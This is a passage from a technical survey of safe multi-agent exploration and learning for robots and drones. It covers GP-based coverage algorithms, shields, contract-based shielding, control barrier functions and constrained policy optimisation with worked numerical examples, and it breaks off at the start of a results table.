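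Suppose places A and B are ten steps apart and have almost the same upper bound. A reading at A lowers A's bound slightly, so the plan switches to B. A reading at B then lowers B's bound, and the plan switches back to A. The drone could spend nearly all its time travelling between them.

Their algorithm, MAC-DT, prevents this with the doubling trick. It divides time into episodes and chooses new destinations only when an episode ends. An episode ends when the number of readings from some cell doubles or when a drone measures a cell for the first time. A drone that has eight readings from A therefore stays there until it has sixteen, unless readings from another cell end the episode first. Early on, when most cells are new, the plan may change at almost every step.

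Because a cell's count can double only a limited number of times, each cell can end at most $1+\log_2 T$ episodes in $T$ steps. On an 8 by 8 grid, a million steps contain at most about 1,340 episodes. The longest trip is 14 steps, so travelling takes up less than 2% of the time. For a run of 10,000 steps, the same calculation gives a limit of about 12,800 steps of travel, which is longer than the run itself, so the bound is useful only for long runs.

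The resulting regret, measured against the fraction of the best coverage that the placement algorithm guarantees, grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. If the drones run 100 times as long, the bound on the average loss per step falls to about a tenth. The regret of an earlier method by Wei and colleagues, which also counts losses in transit, grows as $T^{2/3}$, so the average loss falls only to about a fifth.

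MAC-DT doesn't need a bound on the kernel norm. For the 8 by 8 grid and $\delta=0.05$, its multiplier starts at 3.9 and reaches 5.8 by the hundredth episode. Instead, the proof assumes that the density is a random draw from the GP the drones use, which may be just as hard to justify as a norm bound.

In simulations with 3, 6 and 10 agents, MAC-DT's regret soon levelled off. A version of MaCOpt that chose new destinations whenever all agents had arrived kept losing coverage faster than MAC-DT did.

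### A safe variant without a proof

Zhang and colleagues also describe a version for unknown hazards. It takes its destinations from SafeMaC and plans routes only through cells it has certified as safe. It calculates a route's length by adding up the estimated safety values of its cells, so a barely safe cell adds less length. A route through five cells with a value of 2 has length 10, while one through five cells with a value of 0.5 has length 2.5. Drones therefore tend to fly near the edge of the certified area, where their readings extend it most.

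In the simulation, this version reached the best coverage after about 50 samples, while none of the alternatives reached it within 200. One alternative, which used the doubling trick but ordinary route lengths, was only slightly better than SafeMaC with shortest-path planning, so most of the improvement came from flying along the edge. This is a good strategy if the confidence bounds are right, but errors in them are most likely to endanger a drone at the edge. The comparison measured regret but did not count unsafe steps.

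Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover safety. Part of a proof seems achievable, because a drone that enters only certified cells is safe whenever the confidence bounds hold. The regret bound is harder to extend to the safe setting. It assumes that drones can reach any destination within a fixed number of steps, but a drone may need many readings before it can certify a route. The simulation also gave the drones prior knowledge to ensure that the safe area was connected.

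Zhang and colleagues tested MAC-DT on three small quadrotors flying over a 13 by 10 grid on a laboratory floor. They projected real rainfall data onto the floor, and the drones had to cover the area with the heaviest rain. The drones found the best placement after 19 steps and 57 samples. The drones handled collision avoidance on board, separately from the coverage algorithm. The task as described had no unknown hazard, so the test shows that MAC-DT runs on real hardware but doesn't test safe exploration. MAC-DT also needs a central coordinator to store and broadcast the map.

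### Separate worlds, shared data

Drones in SafeMaC must know their dynamics. *Safe Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Hsu and Pajic, 2025) studies agents that learn to act from shared experience in a more general kind of MDP. Its algorithm is Scoop-LSVI, where LSVI stands for least-squares value iteration, a way of estimating Q-values by regression.

The agents work in parallel MDPs. *Randomized Exploration in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines these as MDPs with the same sets of states and actions, where each agent interacts only with its own MDP. The three rovers have the same dynamics and reward function, and their moves don't affect each other, so their problem would fit this definition if they could pass through one another.

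This literature usually assumes that the MDP is linear, meaning that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features of a state and action. The Q-values are then linear too, so an agent has to learn only $d$ weights for each time step. Any MDP with 100 cells and 4 moves fits this form with 400 features, one for each pair of cell and move, but the approach is more useful when a few features are enough.

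Let $M$ agents each complete $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. Hsu and Pajic prove that their total regret grows at most as

$$\kappa\,d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt{MK},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. According to Hsu and Pajic, $\kappa$ quantifies the safety constraints. For one agent, the bound matches those of comparable safe algorithms. One such algorithm comes from Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. In their model every action has an unknown cost, which must be at most $\tau$ at every step.

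*Randomized Exploration in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* states that without communication, the total regret of its agents would grow as $M\sqrt K$ instead of $\sqrt{MK}$. For 100 agents, sharing thus reduces the bound by a factor of ten. With ten features, 50 steps per episode, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\kappa=1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret falls below the largest possible reward after about 2.5 million episodes for a single agent, or 25,000 each for 100 agents that share.

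Hsu and Pajic describe the communication demands as minimal. They can be compared with those of the algorithm Min, He and colleagues present in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which has no safety constraint. Its agents exchange data through a central server without having to wait for each other, and communication grows as $dHM^2$, again ignoring logarithms. Min and colleagues also prove that agents can't benefit from working together unless communication grows at least as $dM$. For ten features, 50 steps and ten agents, $dHM^2$ is 50,000 and $dM$ is 100, so there may be a lot of room to reduce communication.

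Scoop-LSVI can't address joint danger, because its agents act in separate worlds and never meet. Episodic learning is also a poor fit for rovers, since each episode normally starts afresh and a rover in a deep hollow can't be put back at the start. Limiting the cost of each action ensures returnability only if the cost reflects whether the agent can get back.

### Doing without a coordinator

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 remove the central coordinator or add constraints that involve more than one agent. In *A Spatially Informed Gaussian Process UCB Method for Decentralized Coverage Control* (2025), each robot keeps its own GP of the unknown density and chooses its moves by a local rule that rewards both coverage and exploration. The exploration can free robots from local optima. The method does not address unknown hazards.

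*A Distributed Gaussian Process Model for Multi-Robot Mapping* (Davison, 2026) keeps a common map without a central computer. Each robot maintains the part of the model that covers one region and exchanges messages with robots it meets. The messages may arrive at any time, and the network of robots may contain loops. This would suit SafeMaC's drones, except that their safety depends on the model's standard deviations as well as its means. When messages of this kind travel around loops, the means are correct once the process converges, but the variances generally are not, and a variance that is too small would let a drone certify an unsafe cell.

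*Autonomous Detection and Coverage of Unknown Target Areas by Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) includes collision avoidance for agents that search for important areas at unknown locations. Its controller combines coverage with a control barrier function, a condition that limits how an agent may move when it gets close to another. Here too, the agents have to discover which areas are worth covering, but not which are dangerous.

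*Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) deals with constraints that are both unknown and joint. Each agent adjusts the settings of its own controller, but its reward and safety also depend on the others' settings, and it can communicate only with its nearest neighbours. When a distant agent changes its settings, the same local settings give different results. The method therefore treats the results as a function that changes over time and adds time to the kernel, so older measurements count for less.

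The drawback is that a proof of safety holds only for a limited time. With the earlier GP, $\beta=2$ and a reading of 1, a setting stops passing the safety test once the correlation between its value when measured and its value now falls below about 0.9. An agent therefore has to keep checking settings it has already found safe. The method worked in simulations, but it tunes controllers and does not move agents through unknown terrain, so the problem of returning to a safe place does not arise.

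In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson also deal with requirements that link agents. They test their method on a navigation task with independent transitions, as in the rover problem, and leave coupled dynamics to future work.

Agents can share knowledge of hazards without sending messages. If a rover swerves on apparently open ground, others can infer that something is there. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to robots whose safety filters correct any dangerous action. An observer infers from the corrected actions which constraint caused the correction. Nguyen and colleagues give conditions under which this is possible, prove that the estimates converge, and test the method in simulation and on four-legged robots. Their planner keeps the robots safe without a coordinator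 if the filters start to act far enough from a hazard for an observer to learn about it before reaching it.

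## 2021 to 2026: filters that block jointly unsafe actions

SafeMaC keeps drones off dangerous ground, but its theorem doesn't cover collisions. The 2020 method accounts for collisions but estimates the risk only for the next step. Since 2021, researchers have built filters that keep a whole team out of forbidden joint states for as long as it operates. One such filter, the shield, checks proposed actions and replaces any that could lead to a violation.

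### How to build a shield

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields from single-agent learning to teams. The construction has four steps:

1. Someone specifies what must never happen, for example that two robots are in the same cell. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.
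2. Someone supplies an abstract model of where each joint action could lead. It only has to be detailed enough to reveal violations, and for a rescue mission a low-resolution satellite image might do.
3. A program solves a game in which the team chooses actions and the environment chooses the worst possible outcome. The program starts with all permitted joint states and removes those in which every joint action could lead out of the remaining set. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking. The result is called the winning region.
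4. During learning, the shield replaces any joint action that could lead out of the winning region. It changes as few robots' moves as possible and penalises the robots whose moves it changes.

The game also removes joint states that lie outside the jointly unsafe set $U$ but make a collision unavoidable. Suppose a moving robot always rolls one more cell when it brakes. Two robots driving towards each other with one free cell between them will then meet in that cell whatever they do. Their current state is outside $U$, but the first round of the calculation removes it.

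In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) point out that the model used for the game records which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance therefore counts as much as a likely one. The guarantee is absolute if the model is right, but it requires a limit on how far a robot can slip. The Gaussian errors in the 2020 model give every move some chance of causing a collision, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists.

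### Two robots in a corridor

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues illustrate their method with a corridor of six cells. Two robots can each move left, move right or stay. A robot earns 10 for reaching either end and loses 1 if it collides with the other. The penalty can't prevent collisions during learning, because the robots have to try unsafe moves to discover it.

Suppose robot 1 is in cell 2 and robot 2 is in cell 4. Robot 1 can safely move right if robot 2 stays, and robot 2 can safely move left if robot 1 stays. If they make both moves at once, they collide in cell 3. The other eight joint moves are safe. A single shield that receives both moves before the robots carry them out has to intervene only to prevent this collision, and it can do so by holding back either robot.

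The rule also forbids robots in neighbouring cells from swapping places, a crash that the 2020 model could miss.

### One shield or several

On four small maps with two robots, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compared learning with and without a central shield, which monitors the whole team. The robots used CQ-learning, which takes other robots into account only where conflicts occur. After 1,000 training episodes, robots without a shield still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in the evaluation, depending on the map. Robots with a shield had none, and on three of the four maps they also collected more reward. When the collision penalty was raised instead, robots that learned independently still collided, and on two maps they stopped trying to reach their targets.

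But the number of joint states and moves multiplies with each added robot, and on these maps the program could not build a central shield for more than two robots.

Factored shields each cover a part of the map rather than a part of the team. In the corridor, one shield could cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. If robot 1 stays in cell 3 and robot 2 tries to move there from cell 4, the move has to pass both shields. The shield for cells 1 to 3 blocks it, so robot 2 stays in cell 4. Because moves out of cell 4 can be blocked in this way, the shield for cells 4 to 6 must keep other robots out of cell 4 until robot 2 has left.

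ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested factored shields with four agents on two navigation tasks. The agents had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes, compared with averages of about 207 and 14,419 without shields. However, agents may have to wait at the borders. On one two-robot map, the average reward was 38 with factored shields and 74 with a central one.

Each factored shield can also handle only a limited number of agents at a time. Brorholt and colleagues object that the approach saves little computation unless very few agents ever interact. It would work poorly, for example, with twenty rovers that all head for the same peak.

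### Shields that need no communication

Both kinds of shield need the robots' intended moves in advance, so they can't be used for rovers that don't communicate. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) therefore split a central shield into a separate list of permitted actions for each agent. According to Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the construction starts with one safe joint action. It then adds actions to the individual lists as long as every combination of listed actions remains safe and each agent can still work out the shield's current state from its own observations.

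When the robots are in cells 2 and 4, the construction can start with both robots staying. If it then adds "left" and "right" for robot 1, it can't add "left" for robot 2.

| Rule | Robot 1 may | Robot 2 may | Safe joint moves kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | do anything | do anything, unless both enter cell 3 | 8 of 8 |
| Separate lists | move left, stay, move right | stay, move right | 6 of 8 |
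| Only moves that are safe whatever the other does | move left, stay | stay, move right | 4 of 8 |

Separate lists fix in advance which robot gives way, whereas two rovers running the 2020 algorithm each have to guess what the other will do. However, the lists may give the right of way to the wrong robot. For example, these lists stop robot 2 from entering cell 3 first, even if the team would earn more that way.

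A shield is harder to split among agents when they observe only part of the state. Melcer and colleagues (2024) and *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) address this case.

### A chain of promises

Splitting a central shield still requires building one first. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by computing each agent's shield separately, using only the variables that agent observes. Their example is a column of ten cars, numbered from the back. The front car drives freely, and each of the others must stay more than 0 but less than 200 metres behind the car ahead. Once a second, a car chooses to coast, or to brake or accelerate at 2 m/s². It observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

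Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so cars can reverse. Suppose two cars are driving at 20 m/s and the rear one wants to coast for one more second. In the worst case, the car ahead starts braking now and continues until it is reversing at 10 m/s. The rear car starts braking a second later, and by the time their speeds match after 16 seconds, the gap has shrunk by 30 metres. So the shield must forbid coasting if the gap is 30 metres or less. A filter that looked only one second ahead would allow it with a gap of just over 1 metre.

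Computing these shields separately works for car 1, at the back, but fails for all the others. Car 2 can't prevent car 1 from running into it. After such a crash, both cars stop, and car 2 can no longer control its distance from car 3. Car 2 can't rule this out on its own, so no shield exists for it.

Brorholt and colleagues solve this by letting car 2 assume that car 1 will never hit it, which car 1's shield guarantees. Car 3 relies on car 2 in the same way, and so on up the column. If $\langle A\rangle\,C\,\langle G\rangle$ means that component $C$ guarantees $G$ provided that $A$ holds, the proof has the form

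$$\langle\text{true}\rangle\,C_1\,\langle G_1\rangle,\quad \langle G_1\rangle\,C_2\,\langle G_2\rangle,\quad\dots,\quad \langle G_{n-1}\rangle\,C_n\,\langle\phi\rangle,$$

where $\phi$ is the safety rule for the whole team. The first guarantee needs no assumption, and each of the others rests on guarantees already proved. The cars don't have to communicate on the road, because the promises are built into their shields. In two case studies, this reduced the time needed to compute the shields from hours to seconds.

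If car 4 breaks its promise and hits car 5, the proof no longer covers car 5 or any car further forward that relies on it. The guarantees for cars 1 to 3 still hold, since they don't depend on car 4's promise.

### Promises in a circle

A chain requires an order in which no agent relies on a later one, and some tasks have no such order. The contract-based shields that Adalat and colleagues published in June 2026 let agents rely on one another in a circle. A contract is a list of promises, one per agent, that together imply the team's safety rule. In the corridor, robot 2 could promise never to move left while robot 1 is two cells away, which would allow robot 1 to move right.

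Circular reasoning is risky. If each of two agents keeps its promise only as long as the other does, both can break their promises without contradicting either statement. Adalat and colleagues therefore check the whole contract at once. They look for a set $W$ of joint states in which no promise has been broken, and for each state in $W$ a list $R^i$ of permitted actions for every agent $i$, such that

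$$\text{every possible next state lies in } W\quad\text{for all } (a^1,\dots,a^n)\in R^1\times\dots\times R^n.$$

If the team starts in $W$ and each agent keeps to its list, the team stays in $W$. No promise is ever broken, so the team's safety rule always holds. Agents don't have to exchange messages during operation, provided each can work out its own list from what it observes.

The proof assumes that every action comes from the lists. If robot 2 takes an action outside its list and moves left while robot 1 moves right, they collide, and robot 1's shield has no other way to prevent this. Only the most restrictive rule in the corridor table protects robot 1 from a partner whose actions are not limited to a list. The 19 other rovers in the 2020 experiment had no such limit.

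The contract must also be useful. Adalat and colleagues first collect contracts that pass the check, then let the learning process try them and favour those that give the team more reward. This is safe because the team uses only checked contracts and changes contract only between episodes. If the collection includes a contract that permits the best safe policy, using separate lists does not lower the best reward the team can safely achieve. That policy needs only one joint action in each state, which lists with one action each can always express.

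One of their six test tasks requires a joint form of returnability. Two agents stand on pressure plates that hold doors open while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches its goal, so its shield would have to keep it out of the doorways if the other two could leave at any moment. Once they promise to stay, it can go through. The test for a way back does not check whether a teammate is blocking the route, a weakness it shares with the 2020 return test.

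In three of the six tasks, no ordinary factored shield could enforce the rule. In the other three, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using ordinary factored shields, and nearly as much as a centrally controlled team. However, the standard tasks have only two or three agents, and each setting had three runs. The search examined up to 12,001 candidate contracts per task and approved at most 390, so finding good contracts for a large team could be difficult.

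### Control barrier functions

Shields need a finite list of states. For robots that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function (CBF), a function $b(s)$ that is at least 0 exactly where the state is safe. Suppose the robot moves according to $\dot s=f(s)+g(s)a$, where $a$ is its action. Then $b$ is a CBF if in every safe state some available action satisfies

$$\nabla b(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+g(s)a\big)+\alpha(b(s))\ge 0.$$

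The first term is the rate at which $b$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The closer the robot is to danger, the more slowly $b$ may fall, and at the boundary $b$ must not fall. A robot that starts in a safe state and always chooses actions that meet this condition stays safe.

Suppose two robots are 5 metres apart and must stay at least 1 metre apart, so that $b=5-1=4$. With $\alpha(b)=0.5\,b$, the distance may initially shrink at no more than 2 m/s. If the robots approach as fast as the limit allows, $b$ equals $4e^{-0.5t}$ after $t$ seconds, which is 1.5 after two seconds and 0.03 after ten, but never 0.

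The limit of 2 m/s applies to their combined speed. If each robot assumes the other is standing still, both may drive at 2 m/s and approach each other at 4 m/s. As in the corridor problem, the robots have to observe each other's motion or agree to drive at no more than 1 m/s each.

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) combines CBFs with learning on two levels. The upper level chooses a skill for each agent. The lower level carries it out by solving a small optimisation problem at every step to find the best action that satisfies the CBF inequalities. Learning can adjust $\alpha$ and the objective, but not the definition of a safe state.

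Ahmad and colleagues tested the method on five road layouts in a driving simulator and on three navigation tasks with laser sensors. The roads carried many vehicles, and a new one appeared whenever another reached its destination, crashed or left the road. They report success and safety rates of at least 95%.

The theorem guarantees safety if the constraints hold at the start and every action satisfies the inequalities, so the safety rate should be 100% under those conditions. Some of the 5% shortfall may be vehicles that hit nothing but failed to arrive. But a vehicle with limited brakes may also have no action that satisfies all the inequalities, or a new vehicle may appear too close to another. The upper level's reward includes a penalty for safety violations, which would never apply if the theorem's conditions always held.

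### Constraint manifolds

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, replace the optimisation problem with a formula. They write each constraint as $h(s)\le 0$ and add a variable $\mu\ge 0$ for the remaining margin:

$$h(s)+\mu=0.$$

For the two robots 5 metres apart, $h=1-5=-4$ and $\mu=4$. The combinations of $s$ and $\mu$ that satisfy the equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. The controller removes any part of the robot's proposed motion that would move $(s,\mu)$ off this surface. The margin $\mu$ changes more slowly as it shrinks, so it never reaches 0.

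On the same hardware, 200,000 training iterations would take about 9 hours with this formula and 137 hours with a CBF controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step.

Guo and colleagues prove that the team stays safe under what they call mild assumptions:

- Each robot's state stays within a bounded region, and some states are safe.
- The constraints change smoothly as the robots move.
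- When a robot reaches the limit of several constraints at once, they are independent of each other and no more numerous than its control inputs.
- Each robot's controls affect only its own motion, as with factorised transitions.
- Both robots in a pair have the same collision constraint.
- Each robot observes the position and velocity of every neighbour.

The robots must also start in a safe state, have known equations of motion and be physically able to carry out the corrected action. The proof assumes continuous time.

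The condition on simultaneous constraints is more restrictive in a crowd. A robot moving in a plane has two control inputs, so the proof doesn't cover a robot constrained by three neighbours at once. Observing the neighbours' velocities may not be enough either. The required distance includes a braking margin that depends on how fast two robots are approaching each other. To know how this margin is changing, a robot needs its neighbour's current acceleration, which the neighbour is choosing at the same moment.

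The experiments used three agents in training. The safety rate is the percentage of agents that stay safe for a whole run, and the success rate is the percentage that also reach their goals.

| Task | Safe, no filter | Safe, filter only | Safe, filter and learned subgoals | Success, filter and learned subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 32.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 87.3% |
| Reach assigned goals | 62.4% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 71.9% |
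| Form a line | 33.3% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 85.8% |
| Reach assigned goals with bicycle steering | 61.0% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 64.7% |
| Fly drones, simplified dynamics | 74.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93.7% |
| Fly drones, full dynamics | 74.2% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The filter accounts for most of the safety. Learned subgoals mainly help agents that would otherwise get stuck. Safety stayed close to 100% in tests with up to 21 agents or obstacles on a map of the same size.

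The safety rate is calculated per agent, so it can understate the share of runs with a violation. With three agents, a rate of 98.6% means that between 1.4% and 4.2% of runs included a violation. Guo and colleagues attribute the violations to departures from the proof's conditions. The controller acts in discrete time steps, accounts for only the three nearest neighbours or obstacles, sometimes has more constraints than inputs, and must estimate its neighbours' states.

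### What each filter needs

| Filter | Knowledge of movement | Knowledge of danger | Communication during operation | Protection from the first training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | all possible results of joint actions, in a coarse model | forbidden joint states | every agent submits its move | yes |
| Factored shields | the same, for each part of the map | forbidden joint states | agents submit moves to local shields | yes |
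| Melcer and colleagues' separate lists | same as the central shield | forbidden joint states | none | yes |
| Chain of promises | all possible changes in what an agent observes | forbidden joint states and suitable promises | none | yes |
| Contracts | finite model that captures all relevant outcomes | forbidden joint states; a search finds the promises | none, but agents agree on a contract between training episodes | yes |
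| CBFs with learned skills | equations of motion | constraint functions | none, but agents observe neighbours | yes, if the inequalities always have a solution |
| Constraint manifold | equations of motion | constraint functions | none, but agents observe neighbours | yes, apart from violations below 2% |

None of these filters gives the Mars rovers a way to learn which ground is too low, which is their main difficulty. The rovers know $U$ in advance, so any of the filters could use it, provided that wheel slip has a limit and the other rovers cooperate. The agents with laser sensors detect unmapped obstacles, but they know beforehand that every obstacle is dangerous and can see it before they reach it. A rover has to learn about a hollow from noisy altitude readings, and it may have to enter the hollow to take the reading that shows whether the ground is too low.

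### Adding a learned map of the ground

A GP could supply the missing knowledge, but running a GP filter and a collision shield one after the other isn't enough. Suppose robot 1 is in cell 3 of the corridor, robot 2 is in cell 4, and there is an undiscovered pit in cell 5. Robot 1 selects "right" and robot 2 selects "stay". The shield can prevent the collision by holding robot 1 back or by moving robot 2 into the pit. Both options change one move, so the shield's rule of changing as few moves as possible doesn't favour either. If the shield moves robot 2, and a GP filter then rejects that move and makes robot 2 stay, the robots collide.

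A combined method would have to solve the game on joint states that are outside $U$ and have every robot on ground the GP has certified as safe. Each reading may change the certified ground, so the shield may need updating. If certified ground stays certified, as in SafeMDP, the old shield remains valid while a program computes the new one, because a strategy that keeps the team within a smaller area also keeps it within a larger one. The 2020 method's returnable set can shrink, which could leave a rover outside the winning region.

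The two guarantees would combine easily. If the GP's confidence bounds have a 95% chance of holding everywhere for the whole run, and the shield's model is correct, the team avoids both pits and collisions with probability at least 95%. If three rovers use separate GPs, each with a 5% chance that its bounds fail, the guaranteed probability falls to 85%. Pooling their readings in a single GP would avoid this, but the rovers would have to communicate.

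Computation is a bigger problem, since the central shields of 2021 already failed with three robots on small maps. Contracts or factored shields might reduce the work, but a program would have to recheck them each time before the rovers could use newly certified ground.

Exploration could also stop without any violation. Two rovers that meet in a narrow pass can stay safe forever by standing still, even if each needs to measure the ground behind the other. Shields enforce rules about what must never happen, so a planner would have to ensure that the rovers eventually get past each other.

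With CBFs, one could define $b$ as the GP's lower confidence bound minus the threshold $h$. But the theorem assumes a fixed function, and this one changes with every reading. A low reading could also make $b$ negative at the rover's current position. For the constraint manifold, the proof allows only two active constraints at a time on a plane. A rover at the edge of certified ground already has one active, so the proof can cover only one neighbour that comes too close.

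## 2021 to 2026: limits on average cost, and unknown dynamics

Shields and control barrier functions need a description in advance of how the robots move and which joint states they must avoid. Much of multi-agent reinforcement learning does without these descriptions by using a weaker safety requirement, which allows a team to enter dangerous states as long as it does so rarely enough on average.

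### A budget for danger

The usual model is the multi-agent constrained MDP. Zhao, Yang and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2023), define it for $n$ agents in a common state $s$. The next state may depend on everybody's actions, and the team receives one reward. Agent $i$ also incurs a cost $C^i(s,a^i)$, which depends on the joint state and its own action. The team maximises its expected reward subject to

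$$J^i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,C^i(s_t,a_t^i)\right]\le c^i\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

Because $s$ is the joint state, a cost can represent a collision as well as a hollow. An agent can also raise another agent's cost indirectly. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car that runs a red light may endanger nobody at that moment but disrupt traffic and so cause hazards later.

The constraint limits the average cost, which is much weaker than a limit at every step. Suppose entering a hollow has a cost of 1, the limit is 0.05 and there is no discounting. A rover earns a reward of 10 per episode if it drives round the hollow and 30 if it drives through. The best mixture of the two routes that meets the limit is to drive through with probability 0.05 in each episode, which gives an expected cost of 0.05 and an expected reward of 11. The rover then deliberately enters a forbidden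 state in one episode out of 20 on average, whereas the same limit applied at every step would rule out the hollow altogether.

Discounting weakens the constraint further. With $\gamma=0.99$, entering a hollow at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of an entry, so the rover could do this in almost 14% of episodes and still meet the limit of 0.05.

### Raising the price of a violation

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by charging for costs. For given prices $\lambda^i$, the team maximises

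$$J_r(\pi)-\sum_i\lambda^i\,\big(J^i(\pi)-c^i\big),$$

where $J_r$ is its expected reward. Each price then rises if the agent exceeded its limit and falls if it stayed below, as in the update rule for the penalty $\lambda$ given earlier.

In the example, driving through the hollow earns 20 more than driving round it, so the rover keeps driving through until the price reaches 20. Suppose the price starts at 0, the step size is 1, and the rover finds the best policy for the current price in each round of 100 episodes. Every round in the hollow raises the price by 0.95, so the rover drives through for 22 rounds, or 2,200 episodes, before it stops. Every safe round then lowers the price by 0.05 until the hollow becomes worthwhile again. From then on the rover drives through it in about one round out of 20, so its long-run average cost approaches the limit of 0.05, as the method intends, even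 though the rover has entered the hollow thousands of times.

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2023) proposed a multi-agent version of this method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, in *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control*. It is simple to implement, but Zhao and colleagues say it is unknown whether it satisfies any worst-case guarantee. They also found it so sensitive to the multiplier's settings that they had to choose different ones for different kinds of task.

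### Small changes, one agent at a time

Gu and colleagues' other method, multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), tries to keep each new policy within the limit before the team uses it. It relies on the fact that data from the current policy can predict the cost of a slightly different one. Zhao and colleagues derive the following bound for a change from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$:

$$J^i(\bar\pi)\le J^i(\pi)+\mathbb{E}\big[A^i(s,\bar a^i)\big]+\nu\sum_{l=1}^{n}D(\bar\pi^l,\pi^l),\qquad \nu=\frac{2\gamma\max|A^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

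Here $A^i$ is the cost advantage, the extra cost that agent $i$ expects from an action compared with following its current policy. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two policies differ, taken at the state where it is largest. The sum includes every agent because a change in one agent's policy can alter which states the others encounter.

The bound is too strict to be practical. With $\gamma=0.99$ and advantages of up to 1, $\nu$ is 19,800. Suppose three rovers have a margin of 0.05 before they reach the limit, and the advantage term is zero. If they divide the margin equally, a rover that turns left or right with equal probability may raise the probability of "left" only from 50% to about 50.06%. The practical algorithms therefore drop the term with $\nu$ and cap the average divergence at each update. The cap keeps the prediction roughly accurate but does not guarantee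 that the new policy meets the limit.

The agents update their policies in sequence, so later agents can account for earlier agents' changes. Suppose two robots wait on opposite sides of a doorway. The team's expected reward is 10 under the current policies, 14 if only one robot goes through, and 5 if both go. If the robots calculate their advantages separately, each finds a gain of 4, and both go. In a sequential update, robot 1 finds a gain of 4, and robot 2 then finds that going too would reduce the team's reward from 14 to 5, a loss of 9. These individual advantages sum to the joint advantage of both robots going, $4-9=-5$, which matches the fall in the team's reward from 10 to 5.

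The practical update does not handle costs in sequence this way. Zhao and colleagues calculate each agent's cost advantage from data collected under all agents' old policies. If robot 1 has just decided to go through the doorway, robot 2's cost estimate is still based on robot 1 waiting. The term with $\nu$ would have covered this error.

MACPO also requires a lot of computation because it must invert a large matrix describing how sensitive the policy is to the network's weights. Zhao and colleagues report that its updates are often infeasible, so it must take recovery steps that reduce the cost but waste samples.

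Their own method, MAFOCOPS, avoids the matrix. It first works out the ideal new policy without regard to whether a neural network can represent it:

$$\pi^*(a|s)\propto\pi(a|s)\,\exp\left(\frac{A_r(s,a)-\lambda A_c(s,a)}{T}\right).$$

$A_r$ and $A_c$ are the reward and cost advantages of the agent's action, and the temperature $T$ determines how far the policy may move. Suppose the temperature is 1 and two actions have equal probabilities, reward advantages of 1 and −1, and cost advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. The first action's probability rises from 50% to 88% if the cost weight $\lambda$ is 0, and falls to 12% if $\lambda$ is 4. MAFOCOPS then trains the network to match this ideal policy as closely as possible, using only gradients.

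The ideal update approximately bounds the worst violation, but only if the current policy already meets the limit. In practice, Zhao and colleagues keep the temperature fixed and adjust $\lambda$ by the Lagrangian rule, so $\lambda$ rises only after the team has exceeded its limit.

### What the teams cost while they learned

Zhao and colleagues tested the methods on simulated robots whose body parts are controlled by different agents, such as a four-legged robot with two agents controlling four joints each. These transitions are not factorised, because moving one agent's leg moves the whole body. They set the cost limits at half the cost that ordinary algorithms had reached after a million samples, and trained each method for 10 million samples. All the safety-aware methods met the limits, and MAFOCOPS earned the highest reward overall.

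Simulated robot hands, with limits set at a quarter of the ordinary cost, were harder. MAPPO-Lagrangian brought its costs under control only after a delay, and in one task its cost then dropped suddenly and its reward fell substantially. MAFOCOPS behaved similarly, but its reward recovered to an acceptable level. These delays matter most for safe exploration, because a real robot hand would have been causing damage during them.

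*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) uses a task closer to the rover problem, in which agents drive to individual goals and avoid collisions with obstacles and each other. Each agent observes and communicates with its surroundings through a graph neural network, which can process any number of neighbours. The method, SS-MARL, uses an update like MACPO's and adds a recovery step for agents with several constraints. This step ignores limits that the agent already meets and weights the others by how far the agent exceeds them. If an agent exceeds one limit by 2 and another by 1, the weights are 73% and 27%.

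In a test with two agents, the training costs settled around the limit only gradually. In the main comparison, each agent was allowed an expected cost of 1 per episode, or one collision on average. SS-MARL had much lower training costs than InforMARL, which subtracts collision penalties from the reward, and slightly lower ones than MACPO. The final policies performed as follows over 100 test runs:

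| Method | Cost and success rate, 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
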